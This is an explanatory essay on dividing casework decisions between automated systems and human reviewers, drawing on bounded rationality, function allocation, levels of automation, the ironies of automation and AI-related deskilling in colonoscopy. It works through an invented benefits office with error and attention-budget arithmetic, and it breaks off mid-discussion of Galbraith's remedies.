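# Dividing decisions between automated systems and people when attention is limited and information uncertain

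## Why decisions have to be divided

An organisation that handles many similar cases, such as insurance claims, loan applications or refund requests, has to settle who or what decides each one. It can leave some to an automated system, which is software that makes or recommends decisions. The system can be anything from a single fixed rule to an AI agent that reads the file and acts on it. Other cases go to a reviewer, a member of staff who decides or checks cases that the system does not settle alone. Passing a case from the system to a reviewer is called a referral. Whoever designs the arrangement must choose which cases to refer, what to send with them, and who or what makes the final decision.

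Dividing decisions between software and people is hard because reviewers have time to examine only a fraction of the cases carefully, and both they and the software make mistakes, sometimes on cases that looked easy. Organisation theorists studied the underlying problem long before present-day software existed, because even in a firm made up entirely of people, nobody can attend to everything or know everything relevant to a choice.

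### Bounded rationality

That difficulty is usually called bounded rationality. Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), explains the idea by contrast with the classical model of choice. The classical decision-maker knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, is certain how to value those consequences now and later, and can compare them all on one consistent scale. Real decision-makers have to search for alternatives. They know the consequences only roughly, partly because the world is uncertain and partly because they cannot do the computation, and they have no general scale for comparing unlike things.

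On Simon's account, people satisfice instead. They form some idea of how good an option ought to be and stop searching once they find one that meets that standard. The standard rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Simon listed two other ways to make an intractable decision tractable. People can replace an abstract goal with a subgoal they can observe and measure, or they can split the decision among specialists and coordinate the work through communication and authority. He concluded that large organisations are "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". Dividing cases between software and staff also splits decisions among specialists, with a computer doing some of the specialised work.

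Computers do not remove the limits on decision-making. Simon wrote that the computational powers of "men and computers" are restricted, and he described two ways for designers of decision procedures to work within these limits. They can find the best solution to a simplified version of the world or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and neither approach is better in general.

Simon reported a significant number of studies in which business decisions fitted bounded rationality reasonably well and perfect rationality badly. Most of the evidence came from researchers who sat in firms and followed particular decisions. This work is slow and expensive, and he admitted that there was far too little of it. The case for dividing decisions depends on the modest claim that people cannot examine everything. That claim needs less support than satisficing does as an account of what people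 do next.

### Attention as the scarce thing

Seven years before the lecture, Simon (1971) had applied the same idea to computers in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces the central passages. Simon's neighbours had bought a male and a female rabbit, and he pointed out that as rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and somebody has to ration what is left.

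Most of the cost of information is therefore the reader's time, which the price hardly reflects. Simon suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. He concluded that a new computer or department lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information that others used to receive than it gives out. By that test, software that settles 1,800 of 2,000 files and forwards the rest helps the staff, while software that attaches a two-page analysis to every file may well make their day longer, however good the analysis is. But condensing information into a short conclusion can hide how doubtful the evidence was, an effect that organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption.

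By this argument, a designer has to budget reviewers' attention. An office's attention budget is the time its reviewers can spend on careful examination in a given period, and every case, report and warning that reaches them uses some of it. The argument gives no figures for how much attention a case needs or how quickly people tire.

### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

Some decisions need far less attention than others. Simon distinguished programmed from nonprogrammed decisions in a 1960 book, and *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) quotes his definitions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it, so that nobody has to think it through afresh. A decision is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, its structure is hard to make out, or it is important enough to deserve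 individual treatment. The organisation has no specific procedure for such a decision and has to rely on general intelligence.

A housing benefit claim with every document attached, from a tenant whose income is plainly under the limit, is close to the programmed end. A claim from someone who lives half the week in a relative's house and provides childcare in return may be an exception, a case that no existing rule or program covers and that therefore passes to someone else.

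Simon meant the two types as the ends of a continuum. He later went further, arguing that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that many problems people treat as well structured are better regarded as ill structured (Simon, 1973). His argument is a reason not to assume that a caseload is simple because it is large.

Gorry and Morton, who preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", made the distinction more practical by applying it to the parts of a decision. Following Simon, they separated finding a problem, working out possible responses, and choosing one. In a simple stockroom, all three can follow a formula. When stock falls below the reorder point, a known equation gives the quantity, and the order goes out. In other settings, the problem may be hard to find but routine to solve once found. For such cases, they proposed dividing the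 decision, with a person and a computer searching for the problem together and the computer doing the rest.

They also held that much or all of a structured decision can be automated, while an unstructured one needs human judgement. In 1971 that was nearly true by definition, since software could only follow procedures that somebody had written out. Systems that learn from past cases depend less on written procedures. They will produce an answer for the tenant who pays in childcare, whether or not the office has a rule for her, and that answer will look much like the answers to the easy claims. It is still worth asking whether a procedure exists, but the designer also has to ask how often the software is right.

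Both Simon's distinction and the question of who should decide rest on the premise that a decision is a choice made by an identifiable person or program. *Making Choices Rational*, a critical article on the shared assumptions of organisation theory and artificial intelligence, challenges that premise with rival accounts. In the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, problems, solutions and participants come together more or less haphazardly whenever there is an occasion to choose. Robert Burgelman, studying the chipmaker Intel, found that its strategy had shifted well before management formally decided anything. These are serious objections to Simon as a theorist of corporate strategy, but they have less force for casework, where somebody has to grant or refuse each request and a record shows who did.

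March also observed in the article that people in organisations often do not weigh consequences at all. They ask what someone in their position ought to do in such a situation, and look for the rule that fits. Benefits officers presumably work in much the same way. An error then means applying the wrong rule rather than misjudging an outcome, but the problem of how to divide the cases remains the same.

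### Three kinds of not knowing

A reviewer or a system can be unsure of a case for quite different reasons, and more attention cures only some of them.

The simplest is chance error. Suppose an office has reviewed thousands of decisions of one type and found that the software got 6 in every 100 wrong. Nobody can say whether the next decision of that type will be wrong, but anyone can estimate the probability at 6 percent. This ignorance is manageable because the office can multiply the rate by the number of cases to estimate the total errors, and can compare the rate with a human reviewer's. The probability is still only an estimate. Simon remarked that models which assume full probability distributions for uncertain events were of little use to people who had to make decisions from real data.

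Task uncertainty is the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, take this definition from Jay Galbraith, whose theory of organisation design starts from it. In their example, more and more clerical staff are leaving a firm. The managers do not know why, but they know what to ask and whom, and a survey of reasons for leaving would provide much of the answer. In cases like this, more data reduces the uncertainty.

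Equivocality means that people disagree, or are confused, about what a case means or what the right question is. Daft and Lengel describe uncertainty as an organisation not knowing the value of a variable, and equivocality as its not knowing whether the variable belongs in the problem. When a case is equivocal, new data may not settle the matter and can add to the confusion. Managers resolve it by talking until they share an interpretation.

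Simon had seen a clear example of this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, and neither seemed to be trying to gain power, yet they quarrelled continually over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. The works administrator saw a playground as a green place in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played together with adult help. They could not have settled this difference by counting swings or visitors.

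Daft and Lengel offered their scheme as a hypothesis, and they granted that the two conditions, which they treat as independent for the sake of analysis, are surely related in practice. Their examples also concern managers and not clerks with a queue of files. Still, the distinctions matter a good deal for referral:

- Against chance error, the office should compare how often the system and the reviewer go wrong and use whichever does better, so far as time allows.
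- If a payslip is missing, a reviewer who reads the same thin file for longer will not find it there. Somebody has to ask the claimant.
- If the staff disagree about what "living together" means, the outcome of a referral depends on whose desk it lands on, until someone with the authority to do so settles the meaning.

An error rate alone does not show why a system makes mistakes. If it gets 40 per cent of some class of claims wrong, the cause might be bad luck, missing paperwork or a rule that nobody agrees on. In the last case even the 40 per cent is suspect, because it depends on someone's view of the right answer.

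### The basic arrangements

Simon thought of people and programs as potential hybrid systems, in which each would contribute its own capabilities. In an office that handles cases, the ways of combining them come down to a handful:

- The automated system decides alone, and no one looks at the case before the decision takes effect.
- The system decides most cases and refers some to a reviewer.
- The system proposes a decision in every case, and a person approves or rejects it.
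- A person decides, with the system's advice to hand.
- A person decides alone.

An office can use several of these arrangements at once, for example the first for small refunds and the last for fraud accusations. They require very different amounts of attention. Under referral, reviewers spend no time on the cases that stay with the system. Under approval, a person has to handle every case and read the file if the approval is to mean anything, so the work takes longer than the quick act of approving suggests.

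The most natural safeguard is to have people check everything, but this creates an arithmetic problem here. A numerical example shows how large the problem is.

### A benefits office

The office and its figures are invented. It receives 2,000 claims a day. It has eight reviewers, each with 300 minutes a day to examine claims, which gives an attention budget of 2,400 minutes. A careful review takes 12 minutes, so the reviewers can examine 200 claims a day, or one in ten.

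The claims fall into four bands on arrival, and the office knows from past cases how often the system and a careful reviewer make mistakes in each band.

| Band | Claims a day | System wrong | Reviewer wrong | Errors if the system decides all | Errors if reviewers decide all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 1% | 3% | 12 | 36 |
| B | 500 | 6% | 5% | 30 | 25 |
| C | 200 | 20% | 8% | 40 | 16 |
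| D | 100 | 40% | 35% | 40 | 35 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | 122 | 112 |

Reviewing every claim carefully would take 24,000 minutes a day, ten times what the office has, so it would need 80 reviewers instead of eight. If the eight reviewers tried to cover every claim, they would have 72 seconds for each. The reviewers' error rates in the table are for twelve-minute reviews, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy from such short ones.

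Even if the office could pay for 80 reviewers, errors would fall only from 122 a day to 112, so avoiding each error would take eight people a full working day. The gain is small because careful reviewers do worse than the system on the plain claims of band A, where they would make 36 errors to its 12. Those extra errors offset most of the errors they avoid elsewhere. The figures are invented and assume this difference, but it is plausible that people working through more than a thousand routine files would slip more often than a program applying the same rule each time.

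The example of an office that has time to review only 200 of its 2,000 claims carefully, and must choose which, leaves a lot out. It treats all errors as equally serious, although refusing a family its rent is worse than overpaying someone by a few pounds. It also assumes that the eight reviewers are interchangeable and equally alert all day, and that the office can tell a right decision from a wrong one. It is the kind of simplified world Simon had in mind, in which a best answer exists.

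## Break the work into decisions and compare what people and machines do well

Before paying a housing benefit claim, a person or system has to decide whether the file is complete, which income counts, who belongs to the household and whether the rules allow payment. Gorry and Morton argued that even a single decision can have structured and unstructured parts, and a whole process mixes them further. It is better for a designer to ask whether software can make each decision, because asking whether it can "handle claims" will get a vague answer.

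### Listing the decisions

The designer can start with a few dozen recent files, some ordinary and some that caused trouble, and follow each from arrival to payment with the staff who handled it. Every point at which the file could have gone another way is a decision. That includes choices nobody thinks of as decisions, such as accepting a blurred payslip as good enough. For each one the designer records:

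- its stakes, meaning what a wrong answer costs and who bears the cost
- its reversibility, meaning whether the office can undo the answer and what harm remains if it does
- its frequency
- its novelty, meaning how often a case fits no existing rule
- how soon an error shows, if it ever does

For the invented benefits office, part of the inventory might look like this.

| Decision | Stakes | Reversibility | Frequency | Novelty | When an error shows |
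|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the file complete? | Low: a needless letter, a short delay | Easy | 2,000 a day | Low | Within days |
| Which income counts? | Medium: the wrong weekly amount | Possible, though repaying money hurts | 2,000 a day | Low for wages, higher for irregular work | Months later, at the annual check |
| Who belongs to the household? | High: the tenant can lose the whole award | Possible on appeal, after weeks without rent money | 2,000 a day, most of them obvious | High in the doubtful cases | On appeal, or never |
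| Suspend payment on suspicion of fraud? | Very high: eviction, a damaged name | Poor | 5 a day | High | After months of investigation |

The last column is easy to neglect. The annual check will probably find a claim that the office wrongly paid, but if the office wrongly refuses a tenant who does not appeal, no record will show the mistake. The office's own figures will therefore overstate how accurate its refusals are.

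*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and cockpits, gives a similar list of factors that should shape a design. It includes the size and complexity of the process, how fast it changes, how often and how quickly the controls fail, and how much it costs to shut the process down. The office's equivalent of a shutdown is putting a claim on hold. This costs the office almost nothing, but the tenant may lose her home, so the inventory has to record the consequences for each of them.

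### The Fitts list

Once the decisions are listed, the designer has to assign each one to people or machines. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this function allocation. Research on function allocation began with a report on air traffic control, *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951). Fitts and his nine co-authors listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines seemed to surpass people. The right-hand column below gives a rough judgement of how each entry has fared.

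| Ability | Ahead in 1951 | With the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | Overturned: sensors do it better |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | People | Overturned for many well-defined tasks, such as matching faces |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Contested: AI agents can change a plan when a step fails, but not dependably |
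| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | People | Overturned for storage, largely overturned for recall |
| Reasoning from examples to a general pattern | People | Overturned as a blanket claim |
| Exercising judgement | People | Unsettled |
| Responding fast and applying great force smoothly | Machines | Stands |
| Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Stands for fixed programs, less clearly for language models |
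| Holding information briefly and then erasing it all | Machines | Stands for ordinary memory, not for what a model absorbed in training |
| Reasoning from rules to conclusions, and calculating | Machines | Stands |
| Doing many different things at once | Machines | Stands |

Much of this happened before the present systems existed. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) already cited computers that beat people at chess, face recognition and lip-reading, at least in some conditions. The 1951 report also stated that nobody had built a machine that reasons inductively. Machine learning now does this routinely by working out general patterns from examples. Fitts and his colleagues had qualified their list by writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

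Recent systems have changed most in improvisation. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce answers in words, can respond even where nobody wrote a rule, though not always well. "Judgement" is even harder to score, because the entry includes no task on which to compare people and machines.

The machine column has also become less reliable, though this gets less notice. It was written for equipment that does the same thing every time. A language model can give two different answers when run twice on the same file, and an office cannot easily remove one claimant's details from a model that has learned from them. An office that buys a language model because "machines are consistent" is relying on a description of other equipment.

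So the list is little help to the benefits office. Its system does better than a careful reviewer in band A and much worse in band C, though both bands call for the same ability. The office has to compare the system with reviewers on its own cases, band by band.

### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list also treats each function as wholly human or wholly mechanical. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels between those extremes. In paraphrase:

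1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it determines that it should.
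10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 5 and 6 lead to opposite results when reviewers cannot examine every claim. If the benefits office's reviewers refuse to approve anything they have not examined, level 5 leaves 1,800 of the day's 2,000 claims waiting at the end of the first day and 3,600 at the end of the second. Under level 6, those 1,800 claims go through unread. Switching between the levels changes what happens to nine claims in ten, although the reviewers' screens may look much the same.

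In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The tenant from the previous section, who lives half the week in a relative's house and provides childcare in return, can serve as an example.

| Stage | What this claim requires | Who or what does it |
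|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Payslips, bank records and the tenancy agreement; an account of the arrangement with the relative | The system fetches the documents; a reviewer telephones the tenant |
| Analysing it | Her average income against the limit; past claims with similar living arrangements | The system calculates and searches |
| Selecting a decision | Whether the childcare counts as rent, as income or as neither, and so whether to pay | A reviewer |
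| Acting on it | A letter, a payment date, an entry in the record | The system, which then informs the reviewer |

On a hard claim, the reviewer makes one telephone call and one decision, and the system does the rest. For a plain wage-earner's claim, the system could run all four stages. By dividing the work into stages, a designer can therefore save the reviewer's attention on a hard claim while still leaving the difficult part to the reviewer.

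Analysing and selecting are less separate than the table suggests. If the system's summary describes the tenant as "living with family", it has nearly answered the question that the office reserved for the reviewer, and she may never notice that she had something to decide.

### Whether to compare people and machines at all

Nehemiah Jordan objected to the whole procedure in 1963, though he accepted that the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct. De Winter and Dodou quote his argument that to compare a person with a machine, the designer must describe the person's work in a machine's terms. Once someone has described the work that exactly, an engineer can build a machine to do it better, so in Jordan's view the comparison always ends in designing the person out of the system. He thought people were flexible but inconsistent and machines were consistent but inflexible, so they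 complement each other and the designer should consider them together.

Fitts had also seen the paradox, writing in 1962 that failing to build a machine that matches a person at some function shows only how little psychologists understand the function. In the same article, he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Jordan's contrast is now about as outdated as the list, since machines are no longer wholly inflexible. A version of his conclusion still holds without a fixed contrast between people and machines. The system makes 40 errors among the 200 claims of band C, and careful reviewers would make 16, but those rates do not show whether the errors fall on the same claims. If all 16 of the reviewers' errors are also among the system's 40, both are wrong on 16 claims. If none overlap, at least one of them is right on every claim, and on a simple choice between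 paying and refusing, each error would produce a disagreement. The overlap can therefore make a large difference to how useful the pair is, and comparing average error rates misses it.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002, arguing that automating a task creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody foresaw. They rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so that a designer can swap one for the other without changing the rest of the work. They advised designers to ask how automation can become a good "team player" instead of asking who does what.

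The benefits office faces this difficulty because it measured its reviewers' error rates while they handled claims of every kind, and once the system takes band A, they will see mostly awkward claims. More practice on awkward claims might lower their 8 per cent error rate in band C, or they might forget what an ordinary claim looks like and make more errors. The office can't tell from the old figures which will happen, so it has to measure again after the change.

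De Winter and Dodou defended Fitts against these criticisms. They judged his list as a scientific theory and argued that it meets six criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and how well it describes the data. Its central regularity is that designers automate a function only when a machine does it better than a person. Aviation, robotics and car driving broadly fit that pattern. They added that engineers cannot use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to prove wrong.

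De Winter and Dodou have a point about Dekker and Woods, because "make it a team player" does not tell anyone whether to automate the income calculation. But their defence of the list concedes that, as a theory, it is meant to explain allocations designers have already made, not to guide engineering decisions. Designers want guidance, and a good description of past allocations may only describe a common mistake.

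In 2014, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett proposed a more usable approach, based on five requirements for a sound allocation. Each party must be capable of every function it receives. It must also be capable of performing all its functions together. The teamwork required must be reasonable, and the division must suit the work as it changes over time. Finally, somebody must have chosen the division deliberately. A plan to have eight reviewers check every claim meets the first requirement, because they can check any single claim, but fails the second badly, because there are too many claims for them to check. Entry-by-entry comparison would not reveal this failure because it has no step for adding up the work.

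### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge showed in 1983 what happens when designers don't deliberately choose how to divide tasks between people and machines. In her argument, a designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much as possible. But designers also make errors, which she noted can be a major source of operating problems, and they can't automate everything. The operators are left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support.

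People who work with an automated system usually have to watch it and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. But she takes over only when something has gone wrong, so she needs to be more skilled than average then.

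Knowledge also fades. People quickly recall what they use often, and they build working knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never learn it that way. Operators also need to understand the plant's current state. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but there isn't time for that in an emergency.

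Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Human vigilance is limited, and operators are also asked to check the decisions of a system that management installed because it decides better than they do. They cannot follow its calculations as fast as it makes them, so they can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If their judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

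Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. This led her to suggest, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea to the discipline's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation, any of which can worsen the problem it is meant to solve.

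The 1951 report contained several of these warnings, though de Winter and Dodou remark that people cite it more than they read it. It cautioned against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down, and gave the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and loses some skill in manual flying.

Bainbridge was reasoning mainly from plants and aircraft, so some of what she described does not apply to an office. A claim does not get worse while a reviewer reads it, and the reviewer can take an hour to understand the situation. But Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply almost unchanged. A reviewer who joins after the system has taken over band A may never decide a plain claim, and will use the rules only where they are hardest to apply.

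### Good days and bad days

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation should improve results while the system works and worsen them when it fails. A meta-analysis published in 2014 tested this on 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or covered later stages. They calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, for each experiment and averaged the results.

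When the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation (average tau 0.51). When it broke down completely and participants had to do the task by hand, their performance was worse the more automated the task had been (−0.34). Situation awareness, people's grasp of what was going on, also fell as automation increased (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. This gives designers some reason to stop at analysis, the second of the four stages, wherever people must be able to carry on alone.

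The result on ordinary performance is much firmer than the others. Only some of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Because the analysis used ranks, a tau of −0.34 means that more automation tended to go with worse recovery, but it doesn't measure how many extra errors people made. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that the field should move away from constrained, artificial situations, and that models of this kind can fail to match what operators do in complex systems.

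If a change in the law made the benefits office's automated rules wrong overnight, its reviewers could examine only 200 claims that day, however skilled they were, and the other 1,800 would have to wait. An office that automates nine-tenths of its decisions therefore needs a plan, in addition to training, for days when it cannot use the software.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Evidence from working professionals is rarer, and the best-known recent study comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months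 before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

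With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations. That was higher than their 22.4 per cent without AI after the system arrived, but lower than their 28.4 per cent before it arrived, although the difference from the earlier figure was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues concluded that part of the apparent benefit of AI in earlier trials might come from doctors doing worse without it. An office that wants to know what its software adds should therefore measure its reviewers' performance before the software arrives.

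The study was observational, and much else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for everything, such as how long the doctors spent looking, which they had no record of. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed.

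Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and the doctors may instead have been waiting for a prompt that did not come. In letters to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov favoured this kind of explanation, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was helping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who can rely on the prompts may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. They saw danger only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommended regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better studies must establish whether the effect is real.

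*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, describes contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed one centre for three years and covered more than 4,700 matched examinations. The study found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who already detected adenomas at a rate of 25 per cent or more improved, and the others stayed the same. But the study team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, which does not fit the Polish group, whose doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

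Neither study is conclusive. The longer one is reassuring about lasting loss of skill, but the Polish figures give reason to suspect that people search less well soon after help becomes routine. Designers can usefully compare the possible loss with the resources needed to guard against it.

The benefits office can estimate whether practice would prevent more errors than it lets through. Suppose the reviewers use their 200 daily reviews on band C, where they make 16 errors and the system would make 40, so they avoid 24. If their error rate drifted from 8 to 12 per cent, they would avoid only 16. To prevent this, each of the eight reviewers could decide two ordinary claims a day as practice, without seeing the system's answer, while the system's decision stands. That takes 192 of the 2,400 minutes and displaces 16 reviews in band C, so about two more errors a day get through. The practice reduces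 total errors if it holds the reviewers' error rate at 8 per cent and the rate would otherwise have risen above roughly 9.

### Matching decisions to arrangements

An organization can use the inventory, the measured error rates and the stages to choose a starting arrangement for each kind of decision. The law may reserve some decisions for people regardless of the error rates.

| Kind of decision | Arrangement to start from | Example in the benefits office |
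|---|---|---|
| Frequent, familiar and easy to reverse, with errors that show soon | The system decides alone | Is the file complete? |
| Frequent and mostly familiar, with a minority of doubtful cases | The system decides most and refers the rest | Which income counts? |
| Infrequent and hard to reverse, but covered by clear rules | The system proposes and a person approves, with time to read the file | Recovering a large overpayment |
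| Novel, or dependent on interpretation | A person decides, while the system gathers and analyses the evidence | Does childcare count as rent? |
| Rare and grave, with errors that show late or never | A person decides alone | Suspending payment on suspicion of fraud |

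## Reduce the number of cases that need a person

Even after an office settles which kinds of decision go to people, too many cases may reach them. Suppose the benefits office begins by referring every claim in bands C and D, where its system errs most. Careful review of these 300 claims a day would take 3,600 minutes, but the eight reviewers have 2,400 in total. The office will have to choose which of the 300 to review carefully unless it can first remove some of the reasons why claims need a person.

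### How uncertainty produces exceptions

Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) explains how this kind of overload arises. People can plan most of a task in advance if they understand it well. Otherwise they learn while doing it, and what they learn changes schedules, priorities and the use of staff. Somebody has to communicate and act on each change while the work is going on. Galbraith therefore proposed that the greater the task uncertainty, the more information decision-makers must process during the work to reach a given level of performance. An organisation can always process less information if it accepts worse results.

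Galbraith described three ways of coordinating work, which organisations add one after another as uncertainty grows:

- Rules tell employees in advance what to do in situations that someone has foreseen, so they do not need to consult each other.
- When a situation arises that no rule covers, the employee refers it up the hierarchy to a manager who can see everyone it affects. This works as long as exceptions are rare.
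- When they become common, the organisation sets targets, such as a completion date or a budget, and lets employees decide how to meet them. Managers then hear only about the targets that somebody is going to miss.

With enough uncertainty, employees miss so many targets that exceptions overload the managers again. Whether the hierarchy works depends on how often exceptions occur and how many it can handle.

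Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, used this reasoning to connect several strands of research on structure. They argued that an organisation should match its capacity to process information to what its work requires, and that several structures can usually achieve this. Too little capacity leads to late or ill-informed decisions, and too much wastes money. Schneider, a management scholar at INSEAD, likewise traced information overload to capacity that falls short of requirements.

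The first part of this theory has better evidence than the second. Daft and Lengel list several studies in which units with more varied tasks processed more information, and one in which communication increased as people depended more on each other's work. Those findings fit Galbraith's proposition, but they don't show that organisations perform better when their capacity to process information matches their requirements. A quarter of a century after Tushman and Nadler, *Effect of the fit between information processing requirements and capacity* (2003) still described that link as under-researched. *Organizational Structure, Information Processing, and Decision Making*, a review of work since the 1940s, calls the field extremely diverse and fragmented. The benefits office can rely on the arithmetic of 3,600 minutes against 2,400, but it has less reason to trust a prediction that a particular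 structure will serve it best.

### Four remedies and their costs

Galbraith offered four remedies for an overloaded hierarchy. Slack resources and self-contained tasks reduce the information an organisation has to process, while vertical information systems and lateral relations increase the amount it can process. He was writing about coordinating departments and managers, so applying the remedies to automated decisions extends his argument.

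To use them, the office needs to know why claims go to a person. Suppose its staff go through the 300 claims from a typical day and find these reasons.

| Why the claim needs a person | Claims a day |
|---|---|
| A document is missing or unreadable | 90 |
| Declared income differs slightly from the tax record | 60 |
| Two public bodies hold conflicting records | 30 |
| Staff disagree about how a rule applies to an unusual household | 40 |
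| Other reasons | 80 |
| Total | 300 |

An organisation creates slack by loosening its targets so that fewer cases miss them. Galbraith's example was a workshop that quotes delivery times long enough to keep its scheduling manageable, which makes customers wait longer. The benefits office could do the same by giving tenants ten days instead of three to send a missing payslip before their claim goes to a reviewer. Some tenants would then wait another week for their rent money.

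It could also widen a tolerance so that the system ignores the smallest differences between declared income and the tax record. The system might then settle 20 of those 60 claims itself, with awards that are wrong by an average of 50 pence a week. Over the year until the annual check, the errors would total £520 for each day's claims. Reviewers could use the time to examine 20 more claims in band C, where they would avoid 2.4 wrong decisions. A tolerance wide enough to release another 20 claims, with awards wrong by £4 a week, would add £4,160 of errors for the same benefit. The narrow tolerance looks worthwhile, but the wide one probably isn't.

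Galbraith warned that an organisation that faces more uncertainty and chooses none of the remedies will get slack anyway, because its performance will fall. In the benefits office, files would wait longer or reviewers would give each of the 300 claims eight minutes instead of twelve.

With self-contained tasks, one group has everything it needs to produce one kind of output, so it rarely has to consult anyone else. Without such a group, a self-employed tenant's file might go from an income specialist to a tenancy specialist and then to a payments officer, and each would have to read it. A single team with full powers over self-employed claims would read it once. Galbraith thought this arrangement loses specialisation and economies of scale, because each group needs its own staff and equipment.

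*A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986) makes this trade-off more exact by comparing structures on the costs of production, coordination and vulnerability to breakdowns. In a "product hierarchy", each division has its own department for every function, as Chevrolet and Cadillac did within General Motors. Nobody has to work out which engineers should design a new Chevrolet, and a failure at Cadillac may not affect Chevrolet. But the divisions cannot lend each other capacity. If the benefits office split its reviewers into four teams of two, each team could examine 50 claims a day. If one team received 70 claims and another received 30, the first team would leave 20 claims waiting while the second had four hours to spare.

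An automated system can also be self-contained if the office lets it request documents, calculate income and issue payments for a whole class of claims. This removes the handovers, but it also removes the chance that someone in another department will notice a mistake.

Vertical information systems give decision-makers more data more often, or help them process it. Galbraith reasoned that once a plan has many exceptions, it is better to make a new one than to keep amending it. More frequent planning costs more because it needs more clerks and computing, and he warned that extra information can overload its recipient.

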